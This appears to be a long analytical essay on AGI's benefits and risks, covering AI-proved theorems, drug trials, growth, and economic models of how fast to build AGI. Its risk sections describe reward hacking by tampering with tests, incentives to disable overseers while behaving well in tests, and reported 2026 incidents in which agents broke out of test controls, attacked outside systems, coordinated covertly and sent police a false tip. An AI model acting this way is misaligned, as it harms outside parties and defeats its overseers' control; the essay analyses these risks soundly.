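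The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is less informative about generality. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding out whether n on/off switches can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are 2^n possible settings, or about 10^30 for a hundred switches. Cleverer methods avoided trying them all, but their running time still doubled each time the puzzle grew by some fixed number of switches. According to the hypothesis, the running time of every possible method grows this way.

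OpenAI's model found a method that runs in 2^o(n) time, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. The exponent grows more slowly than n, so it takes more and more extra switches to double the work. Anthropic's model reached a nearly identical proof on the same day, 16 October, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. The coincidence suggests that the strongest models of that month could reach the result, whichever company had trained them, but it doesn't show which of their abilities mattered.

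For now the practical gain is small, because the new method needs enormous computing resources. Russell Impagliazzo, who helped to formulate the hypothesis, told AFP that almost nobody would notice any immediate consequences (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026). His colleague Ryan Williams thought computing might become much more efficient in many areas.

The third result is already useful. Programmers usually test software by feeding it many inputs, but they can't try every one. Anthropic and the verification company Theorem had Claude turn such tests into exact mathematical statements and prove them. The proofs show that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries won't crash under stated conditions, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. A separate program, Rocq, checked each proof. Claude also found bugs that ordinary tests had missed for years, fixed them and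 proved the statements for the fixed code. The guarantees cover only the properties and inputs in each statement, for single-threaded programs in a simplified model of Linux.

A specialised prover could have done some of this, but somebody would have had to tell it what to prove. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that software is harder than mathematics because a person must first specify how a program should behave. In another Anthropic experiment, described in Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026), researchers measured how much the specification matters by giving Claude Mythos 5 the code for 21 known bugs in which a program broke one of its own rules. When they told it the rule, it found all 21 by writing informal proofs. When it had to work out the rule itself, it found 8 with informal proofs and 11 by reviewing the code as an agent.

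One identifiable use of generality is inferring what somebody wanted from a program when nobody wrote it down, and newer general models are much better at this. Reviewing code without being told the intended rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the bugs, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found fifteen. Some of that improvement may be memory, because recent models recalled many of the older bugs from training. But newer models also did better on the nine bugs that no model recognised, of which Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five.

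### From proofs to patients

A computer checked the Riemann proof in about a day, and a failed attempt would have harmed no one. Medicine has no equivalent of a proof checker like Lean, so the final check on a drug is to give it to people and wait. A molecule can bind perfectly to its target and still do nothing for the patient if the target does not drive the disease.

Amodei answers that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the statistics partly support him. A simple trial comparing two groups needs roughly 16/d² patients per group, where d is the drug's average effect divided by the normal variation between patients. A drug with d = 0.2 therefore needs about 400 patients per group, and one with d = 0.8 needs about 25. Regulators also approve very effective drugs faster. Amodei notes that mRNA vaccines for COVID took nine months, and he thinks about a year from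 start to finish is realistic for a drug that works really well.

Even a very effective drug needs a large trial to show that it is safe. To be 95% confident that a serious side effect strikes fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers need about 3,000 patients without a case. Trials also take longer when a disease is slow to appear. The COVID trials finished quickly because so many people were catching the virus that differences between the groups soon appeared, but a trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's must run until enough participants develop the disease to compare the groups. Amodei hopes that better animal models and simulations will shorten the wait, but regulators would first need evidence from trials that those models predict what happens in people.

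The development of one AI-designed drug fits this picture. Insilico Medicine used specialised software to pick a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, and to design a molecule against it. That took about 18 months, and years of testing followed. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. By the end, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. This is encouraging, but with fewer than 20 patients in each group, the trial can't establish that the drug works. Only a larger trial can do that, and it would still be needed if a more capable AI had designed the drug.

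AGI could still help by producing more good drug candidates. If it produced ten times as many, hospitals could test them in parallel, and ten times as many cures might emerge even though each took as long as before. That would need far more trial sites and volunteers. Most of the benefit would also come towards the end of Amodei's 5 to 10 years, or later, unless the drugs were as easy to test as the COVID vaccines.

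### Economic growth

Amodei is less confident about growth. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is 20% annual growth, half from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's present income in 5 to 10 years. Starting from his figure of about $2,000 per person, 20% growth would bring income to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, before allowing for a growing population. Only the ten-year figure comes close to China's income, and reaching it would require twice the growth rate that the East Asian economies sustained in their best decades.

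A rough calculation suggests why AGI might matter more for economic output than for medicine. Suppose AI makes the tasks behind 30% of the economy's costs ten times cheaper. Total costs fall by 27%, so the same resources produce about 1.4 times as much. This gain is large but happens once, and making the AI better at those tasks adds almost nothing. If AI covers 90% of costs instead, output rises more than fivefold. The tasks AI can't do limit output, so extending AI to more tasks helps more than improving it at any one task. Even with AGI, people would have to do physical work until there were enough robots.

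Measured effects have been far smaller. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. It found that chatbots saved users about 3% of their working time but had no detectable effect on pay or recorded hours. The data end in 2024, before companies had agents that could do long jobs, so the study is a poor guide to AGI. It does show that people can adopt a technology quickly with little effect on the economy. METR's figures from Anthropic showed a similar gap between how productive staff felt and how fast the models improved.

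### Can tools do it instead?

In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Aguirre argues that tools can provide almost everything people want from AI without AGI, because the world already has experts, such as physicists and the medical researchers who would make enormous use of better tools. He concedes that curing all diseases would take longer this way, which he calls "a real cost". But he argues that cures would be little comfort if AI had meanwhile caused a war or a social collapse, and that a society that waits can still build AGI once it knows how to do so safely.

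The 2026 results count against one version of this reply, in which engineers build a separate AlphaFold for every problem. General models solved hundreds of open mathematical problems in a few months, far faster than anyone could have designed specialised systems for them. They were also useful where nobody had stated the problem precisely, as is usual in biology.

Aguirre's own version is broader, since his tools include general systems that answer questions without acting on their own, as well as combinations of AI and ordinary software that people can monitor. A model that writes proofs on a sealed computer and passes them to Lean could fit that description. So the mathematics shows the value of generality and intelligence, but it doesn't show that society needs the third ingredient of AGI, autonomy in the outside world. The slow parts of medicine don't show this either, because an autonomous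 AI would have to wait for the same trials.

In 2025, however, Aguirre judged tools "probably manageable" as long as they stayed about as powerful as the best systems of that time. The models that proved these theorems are well beyond that, so anyone who counts the Riemann proof as a success for tools has to accept much stronger tools than those he was describing.

The remaining disagreement is about supervision. Amodei's case depends on an enormous amount of research effort, but people may still be able to oversee it. If a million scientists each directed 60 agents, as one Anthropic employee did in August, they would have 60 million assistants. However, the scientists may stop understanding the work. Alpöge could release a proof that went beyond his own knowledge because Lean could check it. A biologist has no equivalent way to check an experiment she can't follow, so she would have to choose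 between slowing the AI down and trusting it.

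## What could go wrong if AGI is built on the current path?

People who rely on an AI whose work they can't check may learn too late that its aims differ from theirs. Critics of AGI discuss that danger most, but there are three others. People could gradually hand over decisions until they no longer govern, whoever controls the AI could use it to dominate everyone else, and someone could use it to make new weapons. Solving alignment would remove the first danger but leave much of the other three, and it could make the concentration of power worse.

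### Losing control of a misaligned system

Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, give the standard argument for MIRI, a research institute that expects superintelligence built with today's methods to cause human extinction. It has four steps:

1. AI won't stop improving at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from never beating a professional to never losing to one.
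2. Superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
3. Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

The second step rests partly on what customers want. They pay for agents that finish long jobs, and an agent finishes more of these jobs if it keeps looking for ways around obstacles.

The third rests on how training works. Suppose a coding agent earns a high score when a program passes its tests. The agent can fix the program or tamper with the tests, and a grader that checks only whether the tests pass will score both the same. Training reinforces whatever behavior earned the score, whether or not the developers intended it.

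The fourth step could happen even if the AI isn't hostile to anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more money and computing power, and hard to reach if the system has been switched off. A system with a harmless-sounding goal could therefore have a reason to disable its overseers. It would also have a reason to behave well until it could succeed, so good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

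Paul Christiano helped invent the training method in which people score a model's answers. In lectures in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military. Much of his evidence bears on the third step. He argues that training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, some models learn to cheat more cleverly.

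Researchers who worry about AI alignment disagree about how misaligned current models are. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic judged most current models "pretty well aligned" and said his concern was about later ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) takes the opposite view of current models, arguing that the apparent quality of AI output is rising faster than its actual quality, especially where the work is hard to check. Alignment research is hard to check, so a company that relies on AI to do it could wrongly believe it had made progress.

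Solving alignment would remove this danger only if every sufficiently powerful system were aligned. Even if one company aligns its model, a less careful rival could build an unaligned one, or a thief could copy the aligned model and retrain it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards and with controls meant to keep them off the internet. The models got past those controls and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model that the company had used only internally.

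METR, a nonprofit, investigated the attack independently and found that roughly 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had also exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board as they looked for a way past the test.

The attack injured no one and did little economic damage, but the agents' reasoning is worrying. In *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (The Korea Times, 2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes a passage in which the agents noted that attacking outside systems went beyond the intended scope. They then justified continuing on the grounds that the task was impossible and their peers were doing it. The agents had identified the limit before crossing it, so a clearer instruction might not have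 stopped them.

Amodei called the agents a "fanatically devoted collective" because some sacrificed themselves for the group's success. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Christiano thinks the attack unfolded almost as an attempted takeover would, except that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles to overcome and didn't aim for complete control. Those are large differences, so although the attack shows that agents will break rules together to pass a test, it is only weak evidence that they would seek lasting power.

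Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. That makes the behaviour less alarming than in OpenAI's case. The detection record is less reassuring. Anthropic found one January incident only in August, because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as severe.

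In October Anthropic reported more cases, milder than the earlier ones, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to government agencies. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. One model ran commands on a university's server to finish a calculation. Another sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police marked the tip as spam, but Anthropic didn't discover it for two months, a delay the department called "unacceptable", according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

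Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* adds that the company is fixing or removing training environments that reward models for getting around restrictions. This is some of the better evidence for the third step of the argument, because it means Anthropic's training had been rewarding behaviour the company didn't want.

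In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed on behalf of METR that "low" was the best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but redacted nothing.

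Limited capability is only a temporary reassurance, because Anthropic's models have been improving much faster than before. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again rated the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models as low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

### Giving control away

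People could also lose control without any AI breaking a rule. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Wages equal about 60% of US output, and consumer spending about 70%. A shop sells coffee because customers have money to spend, and they have money mainly because somebody needs their work.

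AI could weaken people's influence over the economy and government in stages. Firms that let AI make decisions about investment or suppliers would outcompete firms that insisted on human approval. As AI replaced workers, a smaller share of income would go to wages, and people would have less influence through spending and strikes. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to represent its citizens. Companies could meanwhile spend their growing wealth on shaping laws and public opinion, which would make these changes harder to reverse.

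In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich, perhaps through a basic income, while AI systems direct a growing share of the economy towards purposes that have nothing to do with people. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and many people can't afford necessities.

Alignment doesn't prevent either ending. Even if every AI in the story did exactly what its owner asked, a company's AI would help it outcompete the firm that kept people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems isn't enough and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

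However, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose influence. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces one version to a point where people can't afford basic needs. A country in that state might well have riots, strikes and elections that stop the data centres before the loss of influence becomes permanent. The milder ending, in which people stay comfortable, is harder to dismiss because they would have less cause to revolt.

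Norway is also somewhat reassuring, because its government earns a great deal from oil and still answers to voters. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still needs its citizens to work.

### Who wants to hand over control?

In late 2026 critics began to accuse AI companies of planning to transfer power to AI, an idea they called "handoverism". The policy writer Dean Ball described it as a "silent consensus", and Axios reported a common view inside Anthropic that people should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems.

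Amodei denied it in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces in full. He wrote that "turning over governance to AI is a terrible idea", and compared the case for it to the old argument that autocracy makes quicker and better decisions. He distinguished governing from tasks such as designing a cancer drug or writing software, many of which he was willing to automate, with limits on using AI to build its successors. Earlier in November, Anthropic had said it didn't expect that Claude could safely build successive frontier models without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

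Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also rejected handing over control. So did Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who has worked at OpenAI. Barak wants people to use trusted AI systems to monitor the others. He thinks people would lose control quickly on the current path. He also thinks his approach would need a cap on the speed of progress, but he doesn't know how to set one.

Mowshowitz believes the denials but finds no workable plan behind them. He thinks every alternative to a handover is worse or would soon collapse, except not building superintelligence at all. That may be too strong, because nobody has tested Barak's approach on systems much smarter than people. But it's hard to see how a voter or minister could meaningfully decide a matter that only AI systems understood, whatever the constitution said.

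The denials also matter less than they seem to, because Kulveit's process can work without anyone wanting the outcome. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" wrote during the dispute that organisations end up giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goal.

### Power in a few hands

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs many people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. AI could remove that check. A company or government with a long lead in AI could use copies of its model to break into rivals' computers, watch opponents, run an administration and, later, operate weapons, all without relying on people who might refuse. A state that feared this outcome might start a war to prevent it.

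If an AI's owner is a dictator, an obedient AI is worse than an unreliable one because it would carry out the dictator's orders. What Aguirre calls a "sovereign" AI might refuse, but people would then depend on the AI's judgement instead of its owner's. Acemoglu raises the same difficulty when he asks whose objectives an aligned system would serve, since AI executives' interests differ from those of American workers or people in poor countries.

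An insider could also train a model to serve them secretly, and nobody can rule that out by reading the model's weights. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) treats deliberately engineered misalignment as a separate threat and rates the risk as low. No coup by AI is known, so the argument depends on what future systems could do. It applies however well alignment research goes, and it counts against safety plans that would leave the most capable AI with one or two trusted organisations.

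### New weapons

Some people would kill on a huge scale if they knew how, and AI might help them. The main worry is biological weapons, because a pathogen that spreads can do far more damage than the person who releases it could do directly. A capable model might supply some of the expertise such a person lacks, and a more capable one might help design a weapon for which no defence exists. An attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill to turn a model's advice into a working weapon.

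Amodei says that Anthropic has seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and that it has blocked potential attempts to misuse them for bioweapons (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). The blocked attempts suggest that somebody may be trying to use AI to make bioweapons, but they don't show that the attempts would have succeeded.

Whether alignment helps depends on whom the model serves. A model aligned with its user would help that user commit murder, while one aligned with people in general would refuse. Refusals don't protect anyone once a model's weights are public, because users can retrain the model to stop refusing.

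Companies can also make mistakes with their own filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports a gap in filtering that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. This was an operational lapse rather than an alignment failure, so it could happen even at a company with a perfectly aligned model.

### How likely do experts think a catastrophe is?

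*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) provides the broadest evidence of expert opinion, from a survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. One group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power was 5%. Another group was asked about the chance of this happening because people couldn't control advanced AI, and their median was 10%. The second estimate should not be higher, because it covers only some of the ways the outcome could happen, so the wording alone may have doubled the answer. The survey also dates from late 2023, before AI agents could do long tasks.

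Hubinger's estimate is above 10%. He knows frontier models closely, but his figure is a judgement about unsolved alignment problems, including how to supervise systems smarter than their supervisors. Christiano thinks a takeover would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He expects the risk to be lower with realistic policy responses, but still exceptionally high. He adds that no such figure is based on a quantitative model or a set of comparable past events. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz relays an estimate of a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, AI capable of overthrowing the government will exist within a year, which is different from the chance that AI will overthrow it.

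A weather forecaster's 30% has a definite meaning because we can count how often it rains on the days she says 30%, but we can't do the same for AI takeovers. Small disagreements about each step of an argument can also lead to a large disagreement about its conclusion. Two people might both think each of the four steps in Bensinger's argument is more likely than not, assuming the earlier ones are true. If one gives each step a 90% chance and the other gives each 60%, the first ends up with a 66% chance of disaster (0.9^4) and the second with 13%.

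The geoffrey-hinton-sized gap in one person's answers makes the same point.

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has called a 10% chance of extinction within 20 years "a reasonable number" to give governments. Bensinger and colleagues also quote him putting the existential threat above 50%.

The numbers still show that many people who know the technology well don't regard catastrophe as a remote possibility. Christiano's conditional estimates also show how much he thinks the speed of development matters. But averaging the numbers would be a mistake, because they describe different events over different periods.

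### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to matter as much as electricity or the internet, but to change the world over decades and remain under human control. They reject the view of AI behind most of these estimates.

Inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to use those products are separate stages. The last stage is slow. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Caution slows adoption further where mistakes are dangerous. A tool for predicting sepsis looked good in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital study.

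Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change the world. An intelligent system has only the access it is given. They expect organisations to withhold important decisions from a system until it has proved reliable on lesser ones. A system that pursued its goals in absurd or dangerous ways would fail those early trials. Engineers can also control systems through monitoring, automatic shut-offs and strict limits on access. Against misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences outside the model, because a model can't distinguish a business's request for a marketing email from a fraudster's. They oppose restricting AI to a few trusted companies because that would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

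Acemoglu applied a similar argument to the events of 2026. He sees no compelling evidence that models will escape human control if companies train and monitor them better. He attributes the attacks to "distorted intelligence", which he says results from optimizing models for crude measures such as test scores and user approval. He recommends narrower applications with carefully chosen measures. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (Breakthrough Journal, November 2026) finds little evidence that the agents in the Hugging Face case acted of their own volition, and argues that familiar protections would deal with most of the real risk.

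The incidents support part of this case. Misbehaviour appeared early and did little damage, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, and companies responded to it. Anthropic's four break-ins required a configuration error, which ordinary security practice should catch. Nothing that happened in 2026 shows that AI can overpower a government.

But slow adoption gave no protection against the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had never released the model responsible, so no hospital or bank had adopted it. The agents gained greater access by breaking through the controls, not by proving themselves reliable. Slow adoption offers no protection in AI research generally either, since a company can use a new model to help develop its successor without waiting for customers or regulators.

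The dispute over whether AI could have a will of its own matters less, because the argument that AI could take over requires only goal-directed behaviour. A chess program has no desires, yet it reliably checkmates human opponents. *p(Doom) Is Stupid* itself accepts that software needn't be autonomous or self-aware to do terrible damage.

Acemoglu and Christiano also disagree less than they seem to, since both blame training that rewards the wrong things. They differ over whether companies can fix it in time. Acemoglu's view depends on better training and monitoring, while Christiano says no available fix is reliable yet, and METR doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Present evidence favors Christiano, though the disagreement is about the state of the fixes in 2026, not whether good ones are possible.

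Amodei's botnet warning is a rough test of who is right about the near future. If agents in September 2027 are much more capable, have the same faults and still haven't done large-scale damage, the sceptics will have a stronger case.

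## How should the gains from speed be weighed against the risk of catastrophe?

Amodei could be right about the cures and Christiano about the danger, so deciding how fast to build AGI requires weighing its enormous potential good against the chance that it kills everyone. Economists usually handle such choices by multiplying each outcome's value by its probability and picking the option with the highest total. For AGI, the result can be to stop at once or to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction, depending on a few assumptions.

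### Jones's model

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023; journal version *The AI Dilemma*, 2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built a model simple enough to solve by hand, in which everyone's consumption grows at a rate g per year while advanced AI is in use, but each year of use carries a probability d of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c = c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−dT). Survivors keep that level of consumption from then on.

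Let u(c) be the wellbeing, or "utility", a person gets from a year at consumption c, with death counting as zero. Society should choose the T that maximizes e^(−dT)·u(c).

One more year of AI costs a probability d of losing everything, which is a loss of d·u(c). It also raises consumption by g·c. If u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit of consumption, that gain is worth g·c·u′(c). Society should stop when the loss catches up with the gain, which happens when

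u(c) / (u′(c)·c) = g/d

One way to weigh the gains against the risk is to compare the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, with the growth AI brings per unit of risk. Jones puts the first at about 6 for the average American today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a year's consumption is around $40,000. If AI brings 10% growth and a 1% risk of catastrophe, the second is 10. Because 6 is less than 10, society should start using the AI, and stop once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption.

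Suppose first that utility is logarithmic, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With today's consumption set to 1, u(c) = 6 + ln c, and the value of a year of life is also 6 + ln c. This value reaches 10 when ln c = 4, which means people are about 55 times as rich as now. Reaching that level takes 40 years at 10% growth, and the chance of surviving those years is e^(−0.4), or 67%.

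Economists use a number called curvature to measure how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility has a curvature of 1. At a curvature of 2, the value falls faster, and u(c) = 7 − 1/c. The first doubling of consumption adds 0.5 to utility, the next adds 0.25, and utility never exceeds 7, however rich people become. The value of a year of life is then 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% higher than today. Society should switch the AI off after about 4.5 years, by which point it has a 96% chance of having survived.

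So the same growth and the same danger justify forty years of use in one case and less than five in the other, because at a curvature of 2, more money can't make a year of life much better. In this model, today's utility is 6 and the ceiling is 7. Even instant, infinite wealth would justify at most a one-in-seven chance of death, since a six-in-seven chance of 7 equals the 6 people already have.

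Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, report that most estimates of people's risk aversion imply a utility curvature above 1, which means that extra wealth can raise utility only up to a limit. In their model, a planner who cares about everyone would pay a lot to reduce extinction risk, and may prefer not to build AI that outperforms humans at all if the risk can't be eliminated. But they call this "uncharted territory", since nobody knows whether the curvature estimated from how people spread their spending over time also applies to how they feel about extinction. No one has observed a population becoming 55 times richer in 40 years, either.

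The level of risk matters as much as the curvature of utility. If the risk d is 2% instead of 1%, g/d falls to 5, which is below 6, so society should stop immediately even with logarithmic utility. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up".

If the two figures are equally likely, the best choice under the logarithmic version of the model is about seven and a half years, well below the twenty-year midpoint between forty years and none.

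People in the same society wouldn't all want the same thing, either. With a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 2%, the average American would want to stop the AI at once. Someone who consumes half as much, and who values a year of life at only 2.5 times her current yearly consumption, would want it to run for about five more years.

### What changes if AI also lengthens lives

In a second version of the model, all the danger comes when society first adopts the AI, and future wellbeing counts for somewhat less than present wellbeing. The economy still grows 2% a year without AI.

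At a curvature of 2, the total value of a future without AI is 325 on the model's scale. AI that raises growth to 10% lifts the total to 342, which would justify a one-off extinction risk of up to 4.9%. If the AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, life expectancy rises from 100 to 200 years and the total rises to 458, which would justify a risk of up to 29%.

The table gives the largest one-off extinction risk that Jones finds worth accepting.

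| Curvature | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Unless utility is close to logarithmic, the case for accepting a large risk depends much more on Amodei's medical predictions than on his economic ones, because the benefit of extra years of life isn't capped in the way the benefit of extra money is. Slow clinical trials therefore matter here too, since the calculation counts the benefit of longer lives as soon as society adopts AI.

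Oddly, the model also gives the same weight to a certainty that 10% of people will die and a 10% chance that everyone will. Each person faces the same odds in both cases, but in the first there would still be parents, cities and a next generation. Jones acknowledges that many people think the second is worse, and that counting it as worse would lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner add an evolutionary reason for the difference, since people who risk their own lives can still leave children behind.

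### Counting everyone who might ever live

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has written two papers on this trade-off, 23 years apart, that seem to give opposite advice. The first, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), starts from the number of people the universe could support. If 10 billion people could live around each of the 10 trillion stars in our supercluster of galaxies, every second of delay in settling them would prevent more than 10 trillion potential lives.

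Despite this apparent case for haste, Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants to maximise total wellbeing should almost always put safety before speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use their stars for one billion years, arriving 10 million years late would waste 1% of that time, which is as bad as a one-percentage-point rise in the chance of never arriving. Any realistic delay would last only years or decades, so it hardly matters compared with even a tiny change in the risk of extinction.

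The argument depends on two assumptions that many people reject: that failing to create a happy person is a loss comparable to losing one who exists, and that wellbeing in a million years counts about as much as wellbeing today. It also depends on the delay being temporary, since a civilisation that put off the technology forever would lose nearly everything that makes the delay worthwhile.

A misaligned AI also complicates the calculation. If it wiped out humanity but then filled the galaxy with minds of its own, the galaxy's resources might not be wasted, depending on whether those minds had lives worth living.

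Caring about the distant future doesn't favour caution in every model. When Jones gives the future more weight and assumes that AI doubles lifespans, the acceptable risk goes up. In his simplest example, a planner would accept a 50% chance of extinction because every later generation would also live longer. This result differs from that of *Astronomical Waste* because Jones's planner must choose between AI now and no AI ever, while in *Astronomical Waste* humanity can wait and still get the benefits.

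### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom conceded in the 2003 paper that the answer would be less clear for someone who cares only about people who already exist, since those people can't wait a million years for the benefits. His working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) considers this view and compares superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

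He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, the average would be about 1,400 years, because so few 20-year-olds die in any year. Launching immediately with a probability x of killing everyone then lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the assumption of 1,400 years of life. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. If people care 3% less about each year than about the one before, the limit falls to about 44% even with the full 1,400 years, because most of those years are too far off to count for much. A reader who doubts that AI will cure ageing, or who values year 900 of a life less than next year, has little reason to accept the 97% limit.

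Bostrom then considers when society should launch. People die of ordinary causes during each year of waiting, but safety research may make the launch less dangerous. If the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait is about eight months. The best wait rises to 2.6 years if research removes half of the remaining risk each year, but falls to 1.3 years if it removes nine-tenths, because little risk is left by then. Very slow progress also favours launching early, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

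More realistically, he expects safety research to speed up once engineers have the finished system to study, and to slow down again after they solve the easier problems. If so, the best plan is often to reach AGI quickly and pause for a few months or years before using it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", but doesn't claim that it supports any particular policy.

In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom nevertheless reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, so he is among the people the calculation is supposed to benefit.

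One reader commented under an online copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim hope of immortality, and that nobody would be here now if they had. Bostrom replied that he doesn't think existing people are all that matters, and that he was working out what follows from one part of a more complicated ethics.

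That is reasonable for a philosopher to do, but most people care what happens after they die, and that concern can change the answer even if it doesn't extend to trillions of future people. The model also has the same oddity as Jones's. It implies that killing 97% of humanity for certain would be worthwhile if the remaining 3% got slightly more than 1,333 years each, a trade few people would accept.

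### A break-even for one year's delay

A cruder calculation makes the trade-off easier to see. According to Bostrom, about 170,000 people die every day. That is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Delaying AGI by a year pushes back every cure it would bring by a year, so the delay costs the lives of those whom AGI would have saved. Extinction would kill everyone. If every death counts equally, a year's delay is worth it when

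cut in extinction risk > 0.75% × chance that AGI would have saved those who die

Suppose that chance is one in two, allowing for a failed launch or cures that don't work. The year's delay then has to cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.375 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.6%. If the chance is one in ten, the cut has to exceed only 0.075 points.

How long to wait before building AGI depends on how quickly the benefits of further safety research diminish. Suppose the risk of catastrophe starts at 10% and each year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk. The first year cuts the risk by 1 percentage point, the second by 0.9 and the fourth by 0.73. Waiting is worthwhile for only the first three years if AGI would save everyone who would otherwise have died, and for the first ten if it would save half of them.

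These thresholds are low compared with the chances of catastrophe that many researchers give. They imply that someone who puts the risk at 10% should favour a year's delay if it would remove even a thirteenth of that risk, however good AGI's medicine turned out to be.

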